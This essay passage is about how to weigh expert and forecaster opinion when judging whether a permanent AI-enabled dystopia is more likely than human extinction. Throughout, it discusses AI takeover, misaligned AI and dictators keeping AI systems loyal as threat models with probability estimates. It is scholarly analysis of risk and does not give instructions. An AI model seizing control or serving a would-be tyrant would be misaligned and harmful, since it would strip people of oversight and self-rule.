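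Grace is right that someone should ask, but the wording of the question can greatly change the answers. In one test connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, which is 1.5 million times the median of 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but they have no more practice at estimating the chance of extinction.

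This is a particular problem for the comparison with dystopia. A question that mentions extinction and "disempowerment" encourages people to think about rogue machines. If it mentioned a permanent world dictatorship instead, people might remember a risk they would otherwise have left out.

### Shared reading and shared funders

Fifty people who reach the same conclusion independently provide much more evidence than fifty people who read it in the same book. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If *n* people answer and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the effective number is

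n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The summit survey had 59 respondents, but if their errors are correlated, they count as fewer than 59 independent opinions. Nobody has measured the correlation. If it were 0.2, to take an illustrative figure, the 59 respondents would count as fewer than five independent opinions. Adding more people would hardly help, since even 2,778 respondents would count as just under five.

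There are good reasons to think the correlation is above zero. Several popular memos at the summit argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers recommended some of them to attendees. In the survey, attendees said this risk deserved more resources. One of the organisers replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. This makes it less likely that the memos caused the result, but the attendees had been reading one another's work for years.

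Published estimates also influence later ones. Cremer and Kemp say that Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to existential risk. People in the field read Ord's book and then answer later surveys, so anyone who treats the original survey, Ord's estimate and the later surveys as separate evidence is partly counting the same opinions several times. The organisers of the forecasting tournament likewise showed participants earlier expert estimates where they existed.

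Money is another common influence. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 one funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. Cremer has said that some senior scholars tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared criticising central figures would lose people their funding, though she didn't know whether the fear was justified. One person who recommends grants replied that they would count well-argued criticism strongly in an applicant's favour. But if researchers believe that dissent will lose them funding, some will keep quiet even when the belief is false.

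People who share sources are not necessarily copying one another, since a sound argument may convince everyone who checks it. Participants in the tournament read the same material and argued for months, but their views hardly converged. This is some evidence against copying, but it also makes it hard to believe that the shared arguments are strong enough to settle the matter.

### A narrow set of values

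Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential work on existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach". This approach holds that there is value in humans becoming something more than human, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the distant future matters most. They doubt that many people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the second belief.

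They also argue that a more varied field would be more accurate. They cite work by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems better than a less diverse one, even if its members are individually worse. This can happen when guesses are averaged. Suppose the right answer is 10. Two similar people guess 14 and 16, while two very different people guess 2 and 20. The second pair's guesses are further from the truth, but their average is 11, compared with 15 for the first pair. Diversity helps here because one guess is too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancel. Adding people whose guesses had nothing to do with the question wouldn't help.

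One reply is that people with much more ordinary values would reach similar conclusions about what to do. For example, someone might want eight billion unmodified humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, but give each future person only 1% of the weight of someone alive today. If people live for 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live in that time. Even at 1% each, together they would matter more than 12 times as much as everyone alive now, so this person would also want to prevent extinction.

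The reply works well for extinction but less well for dystopia, because people with ordinary values would welcome some of the peaceful futures that techno-utopians count as catastrophes. If a survey found that most researchers now in the field think dystopia is more likely on the wide count, the result might depend on values that the rest of humanity rejects. The researchers' views on whether a tyranny could last, or whether an AI would spare people, depend much less on those values.

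### What makes someone an expert here?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein brought together two opposing traditions in the study of expert judgement. Klein had studied fire commanders, who could often choose a good plan without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that confident people make predictable mistakes. They found that they largely agreed, and concluded that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns.

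Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who recognised life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses had seen many babies, and they soon found out which ones were infected. Clinical psychologists did much worse. Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies in 1954, and simple statistical models beat human forecasts in almost every case.

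Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learn from experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback. Nobody has had any feedback about existential catastrophes. If humanity died out, no forecaster would be left to learn from it, and people living under a permanent tyranny could never be sure that it was permanent.

Confidence doesn't help us identify the experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

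Reputation is also less informative in existential risk research than in most professions. Firefighters can tell which commanders are good because they see how far fires spread under each one. Researchers can judge whether a colleague argues well, but they can't check whether the colleague's forecasts of extinction are accurate.

Specialists have expertise on parts of the question. Virologists know how diseases spread, historians know how dictatorships have ended, and AI researchers know what current systems can do. But comparing dystopia with extinction requires combining all of these, and nobody has a track record of doing that. Cremer and Kemp complain that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field. Philosophers are well placed to say what would make a future bad, but they have no special knowledge of whether a secret police force run by AI would stay loyal.

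### Do better forecasters see less risk?

With the 2022 tournament, researchers could test whether people who forecast well over a few years agree about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that current trends would continue.

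The experts did better on AI, though neither group expected such fast progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on the MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on the QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

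The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But faster general progress explains all four, so the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single outcome.

This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI would kill everyone or help someone rule forever, since faster progress could make both more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks. Among members of the public, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower risk estimates, but the public was much less accurate than the other groups to begin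 with.

The tournament also offers some support for using a group's answer instead of one person's. On the questions with known outcomes, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. We can't yet tell whether medians help as much with questions about 2100. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

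### What a median hides

A median can look like a group's shared opinion even when hardly anyone holds it. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, but their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers spread fairly evenly, on a scale of powers of ten, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their median, 3%, is in the middle of this range, but the answers don't cluster around it.

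Experts and superforecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI. The median nuclear expert gave nuclear war a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about 40 times the superforecasters' median. For 2050, the ratio was about 120. When people with the same background material disagree this much, at least some of them must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which ones from their credentials.

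Medians could be misleading about dystopia and extinction even if a survey asked about both. Suppose three researchers give these answers:

| Researcher | Extinction by 2100 | Dystopia by 2100 | Which is more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2% | Dystopia |
| Second | 5% | 6% | Dystopia |
| Third | 10% | 1% | Extinction |
| Median of each column | 5% | 2% | Extinction |

Two of the three think dystopia is more likely, but the median estimate for extinction is higher. A survey that published only the two medians would misrepresent what most researchers thought. To find the majority view, its organisers would have to compare each person's two answers before combining them.

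### Why opinion has moved towards fear of tyranny

People who work on the long-term future now seem to worry more about lock-in and concentrated power than they used to. Hutchinson asks whether they have good reasons for this, or whether something else has changed their minds. She gives three reasons that could justify the change:

- **Alignment looks easier than some people expected.** An AI takeover then becomes less likely, and so does extinction.
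- **AI progress has been continuous and medium-fast.** This makes an AI-enabled human takeover easier than very fast or very slow progress would.
- **American governance is weaker than people might have expected.** She considers the federal government unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

The first reason affects the two counts differently. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover falls from 20% to 10%, a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, other causes add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and the chance of permanent human tyranny stays at 1%. Dystopia's share on the narrow count rises from 0.16 to 0.28, although tyranny is no more likely. On the wide count it stays at about 0.76, because takeovers with survivors also become less likely.

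Specialists also disagree about whether alignment is going well. Some summit attendees thought the problem could be solvable, while others considered current models meaningfully misaligned and thought this would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. The present condition of American governance matters most if very powerful AI arrives before that condition changes. This might happen, since the median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

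Hutchinson also lists causes that could have changed people's minds without giving them better evidence. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made the struggle for power over AI vivid, even to people who had already expected something like it. American politics has become more divided, so protecting democracy feels more urgent. People who want AI safety now belong to a larger coalition, and many of its members find the concentration of power easier to believe in than extinction. This gives everyone an incentive to talk more about the concentration of power, and they may do so without noticing.

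Commenters on her post suggested other explanations. One was that extinction had received an unusual amount of attention two or three years earlier. Another was that people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists. The second could make opinion appear to shift when nobody has changed their mind. If 60 out of 100 longtermists care most about extinction and 30 of those 60 drop the label, the proportion falls from 60% to 43%.

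Hutchinson has become somewhat more concerned about risks other than extinction, but she worries that she is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasons behind it. If others are doing the same, each additional person who changes their mind adds less evidence than the last. Her three reasons are public, so anyone can judge them directly. Someone who has already weighed them would be counting them twice if they also treated the resulting change in opinion as evidence.

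## Should someone who disagrees defer to the experts?

Even without a documented consensus, someone who thinks dystopia is more likely than extinction will meet well-informed people who disagree, and a future survey might find that most specialists disagree with her. She should usually move her estimate some way towards theirs, unless they mean something else by "dystopia", haven't considered one of her arguments, or have a worse track record than she does on similar questions.

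Suppose Nora has spent months reading about existential risk. She uses the narrow count and puts dystopia's share at 0.7, so she thinks permanent human tyranny is more likely than extinction this century. This is her independent impression, what she would believe from the arguments alone. Her all-things-considered credence is how strongly she believes it after also counting other people's opinions as evidence.

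Karim has read the same works just as carefully and uses the same definitions, but puts the share at 0.3. He is Nora's epistemic peer, meaning someone about as well informed and as reliable on the question as she is. Philosophers disagree about how she should respond.

### When two equally informed people disagree

On the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended in 2007, Nora should give Karim's opinion as much weight as her own and end up at about 0.5. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

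Elga argues that letting Nora favour her own opinion just because it is hers would have an absurd result. She could disagree with Karim about a hundred questions, conclude that she had been right more often, and so have evidence that she was the better judge, all without learning the answer to any of the questions.

Peers are harder to identify on dystopia than on arithmetic. Nora and Karim probably also disagree about whether AI systems would stay loyal to a dictator and how likely an AI takeover would be to kill everyone. Elga accepts that Nora may not consider Karim a peer if she thinks he is wrong about most of these related questions. This makes the equal weight view easier to accept, but it also gives her an easy way to dismiss people who disagree with her.

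Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference makes the original arguments irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3, so Karim has judged it correctly and Nora hasn't. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, even though Karim reasoned well. Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, on which the original arguments and the fact that a peer disagrees both count once the disagreement is known. Karim should then move less than Nora.

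Kelly is right that good reasoning should count for something. But Nora also believes she has judged the evidence correctly, so she can't use Kelly's view to work out whether she or Karim should change their mind more. It does give her a reason to go back over the arguments and look for the step where she and Karim start to disagree. Kelly also accepts that if many peers reached the same conclusion independently, their agreement could outweigh her own reading of the evidence.

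Defenders of the steadfast view think Nora can reasonably stay at or near 0.7. Peter van Inwagen disagreed about free will with a philosopher he greatly admired, who knew all the same arguments. He suspected he had some insight he couldn't put into words. Other defenders say the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. This is plausible for dystopia, because nobody knows how much weight to give past dictatorships when judging a regime run with AI.

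But Karim may also feel that he has an insight, and Nora has no reason to trust her feeling more than his. If 0.3 and 0.7 are both reasonable given the evidence, she should also wonder why she is so attached to 0.7. On a steadfast view, she can reasonably keep her opinion, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### What Aumann proved

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people can't agree to disagree. They must have a common prior, which means they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any evidence. They must update those probabilities correctly when they learn something. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

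The proof is short. Let *A* be the event in dispute, and let *M* be everything that is common knowledge between them. Nora can divide *M* into the different situations she might be in, given her private information. Her probability for *A* is *q*₁ in every one of them, because otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over those situations gives

P(*A* given *M*) = *q*₁

The same reasoning with Karim's private information gives

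P(*A* given *M*) = *q*₂

Since they started with the same prior, P is the same in both lines, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

The theorem doesn't imply that two people who disagree should average their estimates. In an example from Hal Finney, two people want to know whether two hidden coins have both landed heads. Each sees a different coin. Both coins are heads, so each person gives a probability of 1/2. Each then realises that the other must have seen heads, because they would have said zero after seeing tails, and both become certain. Averaging their first answers would have left them at 1/2.

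All of Aumann's conditions fail for dystopia and extinction. People start with different assumptions, such as whether the burden of proof lies with those who predict a catastrophe or those who dismiss one. They don't update perfectly, and small changes in wording can greatly alter their estimates of extinction risk. The specialists' probabilities aren't common knowledge either, since surveys haven't collected them.

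The theorem still helps explain why a disagreement lasts. If two people know each other's opinions and still disagree, the cause can't just be that one of them has more information. If Karim had trusted Nora's reasoning and starting assumptions, he would have moved towards her opinion as soon as he heard it, even without reading anything she had read. So she can't dismiss him by saying that he hasn't seen all the arguments. His remaining unconvinced after hearing her opinion is also evidence.

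### The case for strong modesty

Some people think Nora should give her own impression almost no weight. Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that her opinion should count for no more than one other peer's, and for much less than the opinions of people who know more. Her all-things-considered credence would then be close to whatever an idealised group of experts believed.

Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. If he did this for 10,000 trees, he would make smaller errors than if he always leaned towards Adam. Adam also knows that he and Beatrice are equally reliable, so he should say 60% too.

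Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already includes what he knows about leaves and bark, so averaging it with the other opinion doesn't throw that knowledge away. If Adam averaged the two opinions and then adjusted the result because the leaves looked right to him, he would be counting the leaves twice.

The case gets stronger with more people. If their errors are independent, averaging ten guesses reduces the typical error to about a third of a single guess's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. Specialists on existential risk read the same books, so their errors are less independent and averaging would help much less.

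Lewis compares our own judgement to a sundial, and the judgement of people who know far more than we do to an atomic clock. Once we have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. The comparison works well for how a virus spreads, but badly for whether permanent dystopia is more likely than extinction, because nobody has ever been able to check how accurate experts are on that question.

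Lewis's advice is to find the group best placed to answer a question and, if its members agree, believe what they believe. If they don't agree, we should have little confidence in any answer. So even strong modesty gives Nora no reason to become confident that extinction is more likely, though she should become much less sure that dystopia is.

He also describes how people talk themselves out of deferring, often by finding an argument that seems decisive. A student who has just learned why a minimum wage should destroy jobs may think the matter is settled, until she discovers that economists know the argument and are still divided. Similarly, Nora might think it obvious that a dictator with an army of loyal robots could rule forever, but specialists have known this argument for years, and some still doubt that such a regime would last.

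Another way is to find something wrong with the experts. Lewis says this isn't enough, because Nora also has to explain why she is better. Specialists have no track record on existential catastrophes, but neither does she. If their values or friendships have biased them, she needs some reason to think hers haven't biased her, and they may still know more than she does.

### Does strong modesty defeat itself?

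A modest person should presumably be modest about how to respond to disagreement. Lewis admits that only a minority of the epistemologists and other thoughtful people to whom he might defer accept a view like his. If he followed his own advice, he would have to give up that view.

He replies that some philosophers who defend standing firm may mean that a person is within her rights to do so, rather than that she will be more accurate. He adds that other theories, including those about how to act when unsure which moral view is correct, also run into trouble when applied to themselves, and that a view could be true even if modest people weren't entitled to believe it. He suggests being modest about everything except modesty itself, an exception he calls inelegant.

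The exception is hard to justify. If Lewis can trust his own reasoning about something as difficult as disagreement, Nora can ask why she can't trust hers about dictatorships. The objection is weaker against a moderate version of the view, in which other people's opinions are important evidence but her own reading of the arguments also counts. Hardly any philosopher would dispute Lewis's point that someone who thinks bin collection is on Thursday should at least reconsider when all the neighbours put their bins out on Tuesday.

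### When experts might be wrong together

Yudkowsky defends the opposite attitude in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he argues that whether we should expect to do something unusually well depends on the incentives of the people already doing it. The stock market is very hard to beat because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading on it, which corrects the price. In many other fields, nobody gains much by correcting a mistake, so an outsider can sometimes see what the professionals have missed.

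Research on dystopia and extinction is much more like those fields than like the stock market. No one makes money by discovering that specialists have ranked the two outcomes wrongly, and events won't show who was right in time for it to matter. Lewis similarly allows that an important topic can lack real experts. Few people have estimated the chance of permanent tyranny, though many have estimated the chance of extinction, so after a few months' work Nora might know as much about the comparison as anyone.

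But weak incentives make the experts' opinion less reliable without making Nora's any better. A review of the book on the website Bayesian Investor argues that anyone who claims to see what institutions have missed needs decent evidence that they are above average.

Yudkowsky thinks that people can have such evidence, and that modest people wrongly ignore it. He says they reason that thinking yourself unusually rational proves nothing, because cranks think the same of themselves. He replies that dreaming people usually think they are awake. If you considered only that you think so too, you would have to accept about a one in three chance that you were asleep now. You can do better by using everything else you know about your experience, just as someone who has practised forecasting can use what she knows about her results.

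This is a good reply to anyone who ignores differences in ability, but Lewis already gives more weight to people who know more or judge better. He and Yudkowsky disagree instead about how well people can judge their own ability. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians he knows of are wrong more often than right, although they beat chance.

Yudkowsky defers to particular people when experience has taught him to. His colleague Anna Salamon once advised him to improvise a lesson on avoiding the sunk cost fallacy and see what happened. He spent two months writing it instead, and the lesson failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he had gone ahead because he thought he was more likely to be right. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and after that he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard him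 out. Nora could learn how much to trust Karim in the same way, by recording who turns out to be right when they disagree about questions whose answers can be checked.

### Which experts?

Suppose someone in the early 1940s had asked whether a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. Lewis notes that most explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Advice to defer to the experts would have been useless to that person unless they could tell that the question was really about physics.

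Nora has the same difficulty. Political scientists know most about how regimes survive, AI researchers about what AI systems can do, and biologists about whether a pathogen could kill everyone. Lewis discusses a compromise that suits her case. She could work out for herself how the parts of a question fit together, but defer on each part to the people who know it best. Astronomers who doubted that space travel was possible agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration it required, but were wrong about whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it, which wasn't a question about astronomy.

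*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a forum post by a doctoral researcher, describes trying to defer and finding it very hard. AI safety researchers know the arguments best, but they chose the field because the arguments worried them. Other AI researchers are less likely to have chosen their work for that reason, but many reject the arguments without having considered them. The researcher ended up with a range of 0.1–95% for the chance that human-level AI would cause a permanent catastrophe, which could be extinction or "some really horrible dystopia".

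The post does suggest two ways to learn more from expert opinion. An expert who disagrees with close colleagues provides more evidence than one who repeats what they all think. An expert's concessions are also informative. Soares thinks an AI takeover would probably kill everyone, so his admission that he can't confidently rule out a small human future is better evidence for survival than the same remark from an optimist. On the narrow count, Nora should look for people who mainly fear extinction but concede that a dictator with advanced AI could rule permanently.

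### Deferring to one's own group

Nora may belong to a community where most people share her view, such as a group that works on preventing AI-enabled coups. The economist Philip Trammell argues that she should find out how they came to hold it. If they started with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, she should move towards them. If they held the unusual opinion from the start, she should give more weight to people outside the group.

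He illustrates this with arithmetic. Half the population are sceptics, who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. A researcher then investigates. There is a 10% chance that her findings justify raising the probability by 1/6, a 10% chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance that she learns nothing useful. Afterwards, she announces a probability of 1/2.

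She could be a sceptic who found good evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so someone who doesn't know her history should think there is a 1 in 9 chance that she found anything. That justifies an increase of only

1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54

or about 2 percentage points. Someone who knows that she started as a sceptic should raise the probability by the full 1/6, or about 17 points. Someone who knows that she started as an enthusiast shouldn't raise it at all.

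On AI risk, Trammell would give the views of people in the effective altruism community only slightly more weight than those of others. Many of them were worried before there was much research, and people who found the worry implausible tended to leave. But he thinks somewhat more of their concern comes from research than outsiders would guess.

The most useful opinions for Nora therefore come from people who used to think extinction was more likely and changed their minds because of an argument they can explain. The opinion of someone who has feared dictators since childhood is much less useful to her. But she may remember her own group's history too kindly, since nearly every group believes it reached its opinions by thinking harder than everyone else.

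### Deferring to one famous expert

If Nora defers to a single person, her choice of person can decide the answer. Yudkowsky has expressed near certainty that misaligned AI will kill everyone. If she accepted a 99% chance of extinction, the chance of dystopia could be at most 1%, and dystopia's share could be no higher than 0.01.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argues that Yudkowsky's estimates shouldn't get more weight than those of anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about the subject for a long time. He accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and did much to develop the arguments. But he points to several earlier predictions that were also dramatic and confident:

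- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought that it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he thought that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008, he expected a small group with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, after which their AI would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data.

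Garfinkel says he chose these examples because they were bad. He later conceded that he had done too little to support the post's main claim, since he hadn't weighed the mistakes against Yudkowsky's experience and originality. He still thought the mistakes showed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident.

One commenter replied that people who propose original ideas will always have a mixed record, while cautious people avoid mistakes by never making bold claims. On this view, we should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas deserve attention, even if we adjust his probabilities for overconfidence. Another commenter answered that the probabilities often matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing pandemics is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be, but at 50% it is still worth half.

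Both are right, but about different tasks. Originality matters most when Nora is deciding what to read, and leaving out Yudkowsky would be a serious mistake. To compare two probabilities, she needs people whose estimates are reliable, and being the first to see a danger is only weak evidence of reliability. As Garfinkel notes, some people are early because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

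### What happened when the two sides talked

Knowing whom to trust would be easier if experts who disagreed could talk until one side changed its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They worked together to find questions whose answers, by 2030, would most change their minds.

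| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Within 1,000 years, AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being | 30% | 40% |

Neither side moved far towards the other on the risk by 2100, and the concerned group's estimate remained more than 160 times the sceptics'. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

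Over 1,000 years, the two groups were surprisingly close, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. But the second question covered both a longer period and milder outcomes, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the agreement. The sceptics may expect the same disasters later, or different ones.

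The second question is also one of the few to include a bad future with survivors, since a population with very low well-being might be living in a dystopia. But it combines that outcome with extinction. A sceptic's 30% could be almost entirely for one or the other, so Nora can't use it to check her ranking. Very low well-being could also be temporary, in which case it wouldn't be a permanent dystopia.

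According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the participants disagreed mainly because they had different expectations about the long-term future of AI and different views about who bears the burden of proof. The cause wasn't that one side was ignorant of the other's arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, likewise found that people disagreed mostly about causes and predictions rather than morality.

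Both groups should have moved a long way under the equal weight view if they considered each other peers, so either they didn't consider each other peers or they rejected the view. Someone who holds a steadfast view might say both were entitled to stay where they were. For an outsider, the lack of movement is a reason to be less certain, because at least one group of capable people remained badly wrong after weeks of careful discussion. It also suggests Nora shouldn't expect a few conversations with specialists to settle the matter.

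### When Nora can stand firm

Before she changes her mind, Nora should find out whether the experts are answering the same question. If she used the wide count and a specialist used the narrow one, they could report shares of 0.70 and 0.40, as in the earlier example, and still agree about the probability of every outcome. She would then have no reason to change her estimate. She should ask each specialist for separate probabilities for extinction, permanent human tyranny, and AI takeover with survivors, and work out the share herself.

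She might also have an argument that the experts haven't considered, as opposed to one they have heard and found weak. Lewis's test is to show it to them. She was right to trust it if several specialists then raise their estimate of permanent tyranny, but she should lower her confidence if they point to a paper that answered it years ago. Until she can run the test, she should guess how they would respond and allow for people's usual tendency to overrate their own discoveries. A new argument about how dictators could keep their AI systems loyal, for example, would justify standing firm only on that part of the question.

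A better record than the people she disagrees with is the hardest of the three to establish. It could come only from related questions, such as which governments will become authoritarian or how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability. It would have to include her failures and cover enough forecasts to rule out luck. Even then, it might not help much, since the participants in the 2022 tournament who forecast best over a few years didn't agree about the rest of the century.

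If none of these applies, Nora should let informed disagreement reduce her confidence, but it would be unhelpful for her to stop arguing for her view. Lewis recommends that people report their independent impressions in public, because others can't combine opinions properly if everyone has already adjusted theirs toward other people's. Suppose Adam says 0.8 about the oak, while Beatrice and a third person would each say 0.4 from the evidence alone. The average is 0.53. If Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 because of Adam, the average becomes 0.6, and Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times.

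So Nora can report 0.7 in a survey as her independent impression and explain why, but use a lower number when she decides what to do. If specialists did the same, a survey of them would be better evidence about which outcome is more likely.

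## How large should the change of mind be, in numbers?

Someone who accepts that expert opinion is evidence still has to decide how much to change their mind. The example below uses invented numbers because no survey has measured what share of the risk experts assign to dystopia.

The dystopia share is the probability that, if either a permanent dystopia or extinction happens, it is the dystopia. Ruth uses the wide count and puts the share at 0.75, so she thinks dystopia is three times as likely as extinction. Ten experts each put it at 0.20, so they think extinction is four times as likely.

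### Averaging log-odds

A common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the dystopia share, *p* / (1 − *p*) is just the chance of dystopia divided by the chance of extinction. Ruth's ratio is 3, so her log-odds are 1.10. Each expert's ratio is 1/4, so their log-odds are −1.39. Log-odds of zero would mean that the two outcomes were equally likely.

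To pool the opinions, we take a weighted average of the log-odds, *L*, and turn it back into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)). The result depends on the weights. If Ruth counts as much as the whole panel, the average is

(1.10 − 1.39) / 2 = −0.14

which is a share of 0.46. If all eleven people count equally, it is

(1.10 − 10 × 1.39) / 11 = −1.16

which is a share of 0.24. Ruth should think extinction is more likely in both cases, but only slightly in the first and by about three to one in the second.

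The first weighting counts the ten experts as one person, which would make sense if they had all taken their answer from the same book. The second counts them as ten people whose mistakes are independent.

### How many opinions are ten experts worth?

Specialists in existential risk share much of their reading and funding, so the right weight for the panel is probably somewhere between one person and ten. The earlier formula for the effective number of independent opinions gives the weight for any correlation *r* between the experts' errors:

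*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

An average of that many independent experts would have the same error variance as the average of the *n* correlated ones.

If *r* is 0.5, ten experts count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The pooled log-odds are then

(1.10 − 1.8 × 1.39) / 2.8 = −0.50

and Ruth's share becomes 0.38.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits this formula to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). The 1985 paper found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can add "tend to be remarkably low".

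In other fields, the correlation between forecasts is often higher than 0.5. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76–0.79 in medicine and 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. The formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, so we can't use these figures directly. Good forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth. The figure of 0.5 is a guess, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors for existential risk until the answers are known.

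Ruth would learn much more from one expert with a different background than from another of the same kind. An eleventh expert whose errors also had a correlation of 0.5 with the others' would raise the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83, while an equally reliable expert with independent errors would raise it to 2.82.

The result of 0.38 also assumes that Ruth is as reliable as any one expert. If her errors had twice the variance of an expert's, she would count as half an expert and the result would fall to 0.30. She would have to count as about 2.3 experts to keep thinking that dystopia is more likely.

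The assumption that Ruth's errors are independent of the panel's is more doubtful, because she has probably read many of the same books. If her errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each expert's, she would be no different from the other ten, so the most accurate weighting would count all eleven equally and the share would return to 0.24. With a correlation of 0.25, it would be 0.34. So if Ruth learned the subject from the same sources as the experts, she can't give them less weight on the grounds that they are all repeating one another.

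### Log-odds or probabilities?

Ruth could average the probabilities themselves instead of the log-odds. It makes little difference here:

| Weighting | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth counts as much as the panel | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| All eleven count equally | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| The ten experts count as 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The choice between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities matters more when somebody is very confident. If Ruth had said 0.95 and the experts counted as 1.8, averaging log-odds would give 0.54 and averaging probabilities 0.47, so the two methods would disagree about which outcome was more likely. Averaging log-odds gives extreme opinions a lot of influence. A single person who answered exactly zero would pull the average to zero whatever everyone else thought. Seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI-caused extinction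 a probability of zero.

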